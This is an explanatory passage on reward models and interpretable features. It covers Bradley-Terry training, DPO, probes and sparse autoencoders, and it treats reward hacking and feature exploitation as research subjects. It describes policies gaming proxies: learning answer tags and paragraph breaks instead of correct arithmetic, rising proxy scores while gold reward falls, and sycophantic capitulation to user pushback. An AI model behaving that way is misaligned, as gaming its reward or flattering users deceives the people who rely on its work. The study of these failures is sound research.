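# Shaping reward models with interpretable features, and how feature-based rewards are exploited

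## Reward models, interpretable features and the exploitation of proxies

A reward model is a language model that scores the responses of another language model. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train the other model, called the policy, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every response. The policy learns to write whatever scores well, so faults in the reward model tend to show up in the policy's responses. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find and fix these faults using interpretable features, which are quantities read from a model's internal activations that track concepts a person can name, such as length, hedging or agreement with the user.

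Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) open *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, with a small example of such a fault. They gave a publicly available reward model three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, scored 4.47, only 0.01 lower. Adding a seven-word closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

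If a reward model's activations represent a property such as the answer's length, and that representation affects the score, one could find and remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does almost exactly this. It averages the activations over long correct answers and subtracts the average over short correct answers to the same questions, which gives a direction in activation space. For every new answer, it removes the activation's component along that direction, and the model scores what remains. Why this could work, and how it could go wrong, depends on how preference training shapes the model.

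### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x, a response y_c that an annotator chose and a response y_r that the annotator rejected. To turn choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

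Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. If we read the Schrödinger scores on this scale, the gap of 0.18 gives a predicted chance of about 54 per cent that a person would pick the long wrong answer over the short right one.

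Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. The loss also ignores why annotators chose a response. They may choose a longer response because it is more complete, but a model that learns to reward length has nearly the same loss as one that learns to reward completeness when the two go together. They often do. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response is the chosen one 56 to 63 per cent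 of the time in open preference datasets.

Architecturally, a reward model is an ordinary language model with a different last part. A language model ends in a matrix that turns its final activation into one number for every word in the vocabulary. Developers replace that matrix with a single vector w, the scalar reward head:

r = w · h

The last layer produces the activation h, a list of a few thousand numbers, at the last token of the response. The head multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results (some heads also add a constant). Standard interpretability tools end by applying the vocabulary matrix, which a reward model lacks, so the software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures everything along the head's weight vector w instead.

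With the reward model fixed, the policy can learn from it by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its price. The reward model learned from responses much like those of the starting model, so its scores deserve less trust the further the policy strays. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring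 answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, charged the penalty at every token, expressly to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

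The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, scales up the responses with high reward and divides by Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the preference margin:

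m = β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)]

The margin m measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to where it started. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with m in place of the score difference. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model. This is convenient, but the policy learns spurious patterns in the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model to inspect or repair first.

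### Reading a concept from activations

The most common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier. Researchers collect activations h from texts with and without the concept, then fit a vector v and a constant b so that σ(v · h + b) predicts whether a text contains the concept. They use v · h + b as the feature.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting:

d = average of h with the concept present − average of h with it absent

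The score of a new text is d · h. A fitted probe and a difference of means can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why, using true and false statements. Suppose that truth shifts activations to the east, while some unrelated property scatters them along a line from south-west to north-east. A probe that separates the classes as cleanly as possible will lean south-east, because that cancels the scatter, while the difference of means still points east. In the paper's experiments, the difference of means classified about as well as a fitted probe and had more causal influence on the model's outputs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, distinguishes the methods by their purpose. A probe is built to detect a concept, whereas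 a difference of means estimates the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. That estimate is good only if nothing else changes along with the concept, which is hard to ensure in ordinary text.

Both methods require someone to name the concept in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, and then rebuilds the activation from them. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the two steps are

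z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder matrix W_dec adds up the surviving features' directions to give the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Their list is sixteen times as long as the activation, so Llama-3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, gets 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, use an older method that has no fixed K and instead adds the total feature strength to the loss, so that training drives most features to zero. Both methods need only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed.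 The resulting features have no names, so somebody, or more often another language model, has to look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for.

None of these instruments shows that the model uses the information they detect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Then they probed the models for tense on other sentences. For one of these models, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, where chance is 50. For the same architecture trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, it was 82.9 per cent accurate. With random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy fell to around 61 per cent, so most of the tense information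 had come from the pretrained vectors and remained in the model.

The experiment used small, older models, but the logical point does not depend on size. To show that a model uses a feature, one has to intervene on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual test, which is to add a multiple of the direction to the activation and see whether behaviour changes. They also warn that this can disturb several features at once, so a positive result is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism.

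### Relying on a concept and expressing it

Fel and colleagues distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. A model expresses a concept when the concept appears in its outputs or activations, and relies on a concept when it bases its output on it. For example, when a model screens résumés, the applicant's gender may well be readable from its activations, which would be hard to prevent because of names and pronouns. The important thing is that the score stays the same when only the gender changes. Conversely, to refuse a harmful request, a model has to rely on recognising the harm without expressing harmful content in its answer.

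Checking from outside whether a screener relies on gender is harder than checking whether a résumé mentions it. Anyone can see the mention, and another model can flag it, but finding out whether the score depends on gender requires knowing how the screener computes it.

With a scalar head, both quantities appear in one line of algebra. Take a direction p of length one that stands for a concept, and remove from h the part that lies along it, the operation known as nulling: h′ = h − (p · h)p. The new score is

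r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor p · h measures how strongly this activation expresses the concept, and w · p measures how much the head relies on that direction. If w · p is zero, nulling the direction doesn't change the score, however strongly h expresses the concept, as in the tense experiment. This separation into two factors holds only at the last layer, where everything downstream is linear, and only for the chosen direction. If the concept is also represented along other directions, it can still influence the score through them.

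### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

A reward model is a proxy, and so is a feature score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

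J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

that is, if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and leaves out only the kitchen is not, if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean.

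That second proxy is an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is safe only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise it while lowering the true reward, even a change that training would never make. Practically every useful proxy is hackable by this standard, so the definition can't be used to separate good features from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test based on comparison with a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking means ending up with less true reward than the base policy had. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning.

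When the proxy is a feature, the corresponding failure is feature exploitation, in which the feature score improves but the behaviour it was meant to track does not. The behaviour need not get worse: a policy that lowers its "hallucination" score but hallucinates as much as before has exploited the feature.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of how far a learned proxy can be optimised before this happens, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train and test proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while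 the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

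In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not increase the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty on distance limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the proxy's errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that the attainable gain grows like the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

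### Where a feature can enter

A feature can be an input to the reward model. Zhang and colleagues cut a language model off at a middle layer, attach an SAE there, and train a head on the SAE's output, so that the reward is r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, a weighted sum of feature strengths. One can then see which features contributed to a response's score and change a weight by hand. But the weights are still learned from preference data, so a feature for length can get a positive weight as easily as before, although it is easier to find.

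A feature can instead be used to correct an existing reward model. Fein and colleagues do this by nulling length, and *SteerRM* (2026) does something similar with SAE features for formatting. Both leave the model's weights unchanged and change only the activations that lead to the score. The aim is to reduce the score's reliance on length or formatting, so it doesn't matter if the reward model still carries information about them.

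In reinforcement learning a feature can supply the reward itself, as in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which applies the idea to open-ended tasks, or it can adjust another reward:

total reward = r(x, y) − λ · (feature score)

The feature score, weighted by a chosen strength λ, is a feature penalty when subtracted from the reward and a feature reward when added to it. The score comes from a reader, which consists of a model that supplies activations and a probe or direction that scores them. The model can be the policy itself, which changes as it trains, or a fixed copy, which makes the reader a frozen reader. In both cases the target is expression, meaning how much of something the policy produces.

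Finally, a feature can act as a regulariser in preference training, an extra term in the loss that discourages one kind of solution. Fel and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(m) + λ · (sensitivity of m to the concept)²

The sensitivity is how much the preference margin would change if the concept's component in the activations changed, so it again measures reliance, this time within the policy. The policy can still learn everything else in the pairs, but it is penalized for widening the margin through a concept such as agreement with the user.

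The four arrangements put very different amounts of pressure on the feature. A correction to a finished reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and affects the policy only through the final score. In reinforcement learning, the policy can lower a feature penalty directly, through any change in its text that lowers the reader's measurement of the feature. When the penalty acts on the policy's own activations, as in the regularised DPO loss, training can also lower it by rearranging those activations so that the old direction no longer represents the concept.

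## Finding a feature and testing whether it is fit to shape a reward

All four arrangements need a feature, and researchers find one in much the same way for each. They collect examples with and without the concept, run a model on them, choose a layer to read, either fit a direction or pick out SAE features, and then test the result. Good classification can be enough if the feature only has to detect a concept, but a feature that shapes training needs more than that, because the model will change in response to whatever the feature actually measures.

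### Writing examples that differ in one thing

To get their length direction, Fein and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They kept a correct answer, 171 words long on average, and asked the same model to make it wordier, which raised the average to 477. Both answers in a pair are correct and address the same question. The answers in their hedging pairs differ even less, since one opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other just states the answer.

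*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the two averages cancels whatever the members of a pair share. Anything that changes along with the concept remains. For example, the hedged answers are seven words longer than the direct ones, so a hedging direction may also slightly reflect length.

Pairs are harder to write when the concept is something the model does. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions, pushed back in four ways, and recorded whether the model held its answer or flipped to a wrong one. They kept only the questions that had produced both outcomes and took the difference within each question,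 because comparing all flips with all holds might only separate hard questions from easy ones. This left between 17 and 84 of the 568 questions per model.

Even in these pairs, the wording differed between flips and holds, because a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of pushback. In the first layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 57 per cent of attention heads separated flips from holds better than their chance thresholds. Heads in that layer have mixed the word embeddings only once, so they can hardly represent whether the model is about to flip and were probably picking up the wording.

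Layer choice seems to matter less for detection than one might expect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each of three models. Averaged over three concepts, that layer's detection score was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. Fein and colleagues read the last layer instead, where the reward head acts directly on the activation.

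Searching many positions and reporting the best can make a chance result look good. In the smallest of Aamir and Bin Adil's models, the best of 336 attention heads had an AUROC of 0.742. When they shuffled the labels and searched again, the best head reached that level about one time in twenty.

### Detection, calibration and the policy's own text

The usual first test is AUROC on held-out examples, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. A high AUROC shows that the activations carry information about the labels, but not that the information is about the concept itself or that the feature works on other kinds of text. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes on three datasets they had not been fitted to. Restricting the activations to a few of their main directions of variation made the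 probes perform nearly as well as probes trained on the new data. This suggests that the original probes had also picked up directions that were useful only on their own training set. Fein and colleagues took a similar precaution with length by fitting a new direction for open-ended prompts instead of reusing the one from maths answers.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two probes rank claims identically, but the first gives doubtful claims 0.5 and fabricated ones 0.9, while the second gives them 0.98 and 0.99. The probes have the same AUROC but are very different as penalties, because under the second a policy gains almost nothing by replacing a fabricated claim with a doubtful one.

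A probe is calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 0.7, about 70 per cent are positive. *Features as Rewards* selects its hallucination probes by AUROC, checks their calibration, and then plots their predictions across sample text to look for oddities. A difference-of-means score isn't a probability, so one has to fit a conversion to probabilities before checking calibration.

A probe's good calibration on one body of text is weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on another, and the reward depends on its calibration on the policy's text. The probes in *Features as Rewards* learned from the model's own long answers, which a stronger model had graded using web search. Written examples are cheaper, but probes trained on them may learn the wrong features. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog raises this as one hypothesis for the poor record of lie detectors, if they learn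 from lies the model did not itself produce. Testing on the starting policy's text removes the mismatch between the test text and the policy's text, but only at the start of training. After a few hundred training steps, the policy writes text that nobody has labelled, so researchers have to repeat the test during training.

### Changing the feature

A model can carry information without using it, as in the tense experiment, so the strongest test of a feature is to intervene on it. Aamir and Bin Adil nulled their capitulation direction at every layer of three models, on questions they had not used to fit it.

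| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in answer flips, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The direction that scored 0.632 was significant, well above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580, yet removing it had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that better probes are more likely to be causally relevant. Three directions in three different models are weak evidence for this, since the best-scoring direction would be the one that works a third of the time by chance. They also planned to test a 14-billion-parameter model, whose direction scored 0.720, but stopped for lack of money. The table does show that a direction can detect an outcome better than chance without having a measurable effect on it. Even in the model where removing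 the direction worked, flips fell only from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, so most of the behaviour did not depend on it.

Intervention can also settle which of several contrasts to use. Fel and colleagues built three sycophancy directions: one by comparing two training stages of the same model, one by comparing replies consisting only of an answer letter, and one by comparing those replies with a short phrase of agreement or disagreement added. They then steered the model by adding multiples of each direction to its activations. Steering with the third direction could move the share of answers the model changed under pressure anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, and the text stayed coherent. A random direction lowered the share only to 43 per cent. When used as a detector, the third direction found almost nothing in the preference data that had made the model sycophantic.

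A random direction is an important control because any large enough push changes a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker control for this more strictly by measuring how far each intervention shifts the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences, and comparing directions only when those shifts are equal. Equal shifts on neutral sentences still don't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself.

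A causal test matters most when a feature is used to correct a reward model or to penalize reliance on a concept, because both uses depend on whether the model actually uses that concept. The test matters less for a frozen reader that scores finished text, which mainly has to score the text correctly, whether or not its underlying model uses the concept for anything else.

### Why a good detector can be a poor target

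In the compass example from *The Geometry of Truth*, truth pointed east and unrelated scatter ran from south-west to north-east. In coordinates, an activation there is

h = (c + n, n)

Here c is the concept and n is the scatter. The best detector's direction is (1, −1), which cancels n, and the difference of means is (1, 0).

Removing the part of h along (1, −1) leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2), so the concept still affects both coordinates. Removing the part along (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which does not depend on the concept.

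A penalty on reliance fails in the same way. A reward head with weights (1, 1) is at right angles to the detector's direction, so the penalty is zero, but the head's score, c + 2n, still rises one for one with the concept.

In general, if v is the direction along which the concept moves activations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the best linear detector points along

Σ⁻¹v

Fel and colleagues call v the pattern and Σ⁻¹v the filter, terms borrowed from neuroimaging. The difference of means estimates the pattern. The pattern and filter coincide if activations vary equally in all directions, which they rarely do.

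The two directions differ more for some concepts than for others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression directions with mean differences. For compassion, whose two classes separated cleanly, the directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 in two models. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more, the similarity averaged 0.80. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it classifies better.

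For changing a model's behaviour, Sadeghi and Becker's results point the other way. They constructed a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives nearly the pure detector, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They measured detection and steering across the whole family, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In every case, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means at the same level of side effects.

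The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two did 27 to 56 per cent better. Most of that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering.

Fel and colleagues tested the same distinction during training, rather than by steering a finished model. They used images, where they could control the unwanted concept completely. The Waterbirds task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures where each bird has been pasted onto a land or water background. In their version, all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test images show every bird on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type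 and background, so a classifier that relies only on the background scores very poorly.

They kept the image encoder DINOv2 frozen and trained only the classifier on top of it, penalising the classifier when its output depended on the background direction. They estimated that direction from images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Because the encoder was frozen, the background could not move to another direction during training. Penalising the difference of means gave about 90 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80 per cent for a logistic-probe direction fitted on the same images.

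They also tried a range of directions v, chosen to maximise

(squared correlation with the concept) × (variance of activations along v)^γ

At γ = 0 only detection counts, and worst-group accuracy was just 61 to 63 per cent. At γ = 1 the formula gives the difference of means. Accuracy plateaued between γ = 1 and γ = 2, then fell as the penalty began to suppress variation unrelated to the background. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty works best along directions the classifier would otherwise use, which are those where activations vary a lot. Activations vary little along a pure detector's direction, by design. The difference of means is therefore one good choice among several, and its main advantage is that it takes one line to compute.

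The experiment's use of the same bird on two backgrounds favours the difference of means, because that contrast is much cleaner than text usually allows.

### Letting data and language models choose the features

With an SAE, one can skip the hand-made pairs and rank thousands of features by how differently they respond to good and bad examples. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, fitted an SAE with 16,384 features to their activations, and added up each feature's activation over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻). Each feature i then received the score

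s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

A high score means only that the feature is more active on one side. The totals are not divided by length, so a feature that fires in every sentence can score high just because chosen responses have more sentences. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read the texts that activate each top-ranked feature and rate its relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and they kept the 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's rating matched the human rating more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than 2. This agreement shows that the ratings describe the texts well, but not whether the reward model relies on the features.

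Fel and colleagues took language-model labelling further, using chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so the classifier could succeed by looking for the drain. It reached 33.3 per cent worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, compared with 56.0 per cent when trained on balanced data.

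The researchers trained an SAE on the image encoder's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two diagnoses. For each one, they showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active region highlighted. In one prompt they mentioned the drains, and in the other they asked only whether the region was something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. The model selected 24 features with the first prompt and 38 with the second, selecting 18 both times. With the second prompt, it also picked out electrode leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

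The researchers used the selected features to sort 600 further X-rays into likely and unlikely cases of the shortcut, and computed directions from the difference between the two groups. In several configurations, penalising these directions matched or exceeded the 56.0 per cent achieved with balanced data. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in side and position, or because several shortcuts were present at once.

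The language model never saw drain labels, but other parts of the experiment used them. The pool of 600 images contained equal numbers with and without drains, and the researchers tuned the penalty on a validation set grouped by drain status. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points, and a small lead over balanced training means little. The rise from 33.3 per cent is more convincing. A language model can evidently separate shortcuts from evidence in a list of 120 candidates, which is useful when nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

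Without that sorting, a ranking by correlation can be badly misleading. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. They trained a single SAE on activations from all 13 saved checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features whose average activation rose with the reward were mostly about formatting. A feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of +0.93 with reward, one for the start of a new reasoning step had +0.92, and others for line breaks and section markup had +0.88. Over 13 checkpoints, anything that rises steadily during training will correlate strongly with a rising reward.

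Another, more specific cause was that the reward required a correct number inside an answer tag or box, and the model mostly learned to add the tag or box. The share of responses with a valid one rose from 9 to 53 per cent. The share that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent. A developer who chose features for a new reward by their correlation with this one would have rewarded the policy for paragraph breaks.

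An intervention test would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Du and colleagues took the directions that training had strengthened most, which were largely about formatting, and added them to the original model. Its accuracy, as scored by the reward, rose to 19.2 per cent, about as high as after training. These features do cause higher reward, so the test has to measure the behaviour the developer wants, which here is getting the right answer in any format.

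Du and colleagues assembled a set of arithmetic features using several criteria, including whether they were active in the model's rare correct solutions. Removing these features from the trained model cut its format-independent accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, whereas removing a comparison set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added, so rewarding their activation would probably not have taught the model much arithmetic either.

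## Building a reward model out of interpretable features

A developer who builds a reward from features has to decide how much weight to give each one. Zhang and colleagues learn these weights from preference data in SARM, their SAE-based reward model.

### From web text to a weight for every feature

Zhang and colleagues first trained an SAE on the middle layer of Llama-3 8B, using about a billion tokens of web text and no preference data. They kept only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features that represent the meaning of a passage rather than single words.

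SARM removes every layer above the SAE, along with the SAE's decoder, and attaches a linear head to the encoder. To score a response, it encodes the activation at the response's last token into feature strengths zᵢ, multiplies each by its weight wᵢ, and adds the results.

Finally, they trained the model on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. For each pair, gradient descent changes the weight of feature i in proportion to

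[1 − σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))] · [zᵢ(y_c) − zᵢ(y_r)]

The first factor is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and close to 0 when it does the reverse. The second is positive when the feature is more active in the chosen response. A feature therefore gains weight when it is more active in the responses people chose, whatever their reasons for choosing them.

This table uses invented numbers to show how the score would work if SARM had only three features. Response A is careful but slightly curt, and response B is less careful but ends with a friendly line.

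| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Adds to A | Strength in B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | +0.8 | 2.0 | +1.6 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Friendly closing | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.7 |
| Curt tone | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **1.4** | | **1.9** |

B leads by 0.5, so the model predicts a 62 per cent chance that a person would prefer it. The breakdown shows that B wins because of its friendly closing line. A developer who thinks the closing shouldn't matter can set its weight to zero. B then drops to 1.2 while A stays at 1.4, so A now ranks first. Any response without a friendly closing keeps its score.

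The same numbers show how the weight on friendly closing could have become positive. If an annotator chose B, the formula above would change the weights in proportion to −0.19 for worked steps, +0.53 for friendly closing and −0.08 for curt tone. Training on this pair would make the model reward friendly closings more and worked steps less.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar edit on the real model. They picked the feature most associated with safe responses in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else, including the bad responses to the same prompts. The edit can only affect responses in which the feature is active, so the result mainly confirms that the feature is active in the right responses. A feature for refusals would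 probably pass the same test, and a policy trained with that feature's weight increased might refuse too often.

### Accuracy, data and size

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, which averages six categories. Zhang and colleagues compared it with models from 2025 or earlier, the best of which were a 27-billion-parameter reward model (72.5) and GPT-4.1 (72.3). The most informative baseline is Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model from the team that released the 80,000 preference pairs. It scored 71.8 and has 7.5 billion parameters, while SARM has 4.3 billion. About 70 per cent of SARM's lead over it comes from one category, "ties", which has questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored lower than Skywork-Llama-8B on safety (91.3 against 94.2).

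An interpretable head does not seem to reduce accuracy, at least on this benchmark. The SAE contributes to the score, because replacing it with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Breakdowns are easier to read when fewer features are active, and in a smaller version built on a 3-billion-parameter model, cutting the number of active features from 240 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.9 to 62.0.

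SARM still needs a lot of preference data, and it trains all the layers below the SAE. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small head, using 1,000 preference pairs per task and SAEs that other researchers had already released. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and count how often each SAE feature is active in either group. They keep the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones.
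2. They project each response's activation onto the decoder directions of those features, which gives 256 numbers.
3. They feed these numbers into a head with a hidden layer of 512 units and train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

The head has 0.13 million parameters, nearly all of them in the 256 × 512 connections to the hidden layer. The baselines had between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and beat most baselines on two safety datasets. But because of the hidden layer, a feature no longer has a single weight, so SparseRM's reward can't be broken down exactly, as SARM's can.

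Liu and colleagues also gave the head other inputs, with revealing results:

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE feature strengths | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

SparseRM's accuracy with random directions is within 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points of its accuracy with the selected ones. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from information already in Gemma's activations, and fairly little depends on picking features with a recognisable meaning, so high accuracy isn't evidence that the chosen features are the right ones.

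### How far to trust the breakdown

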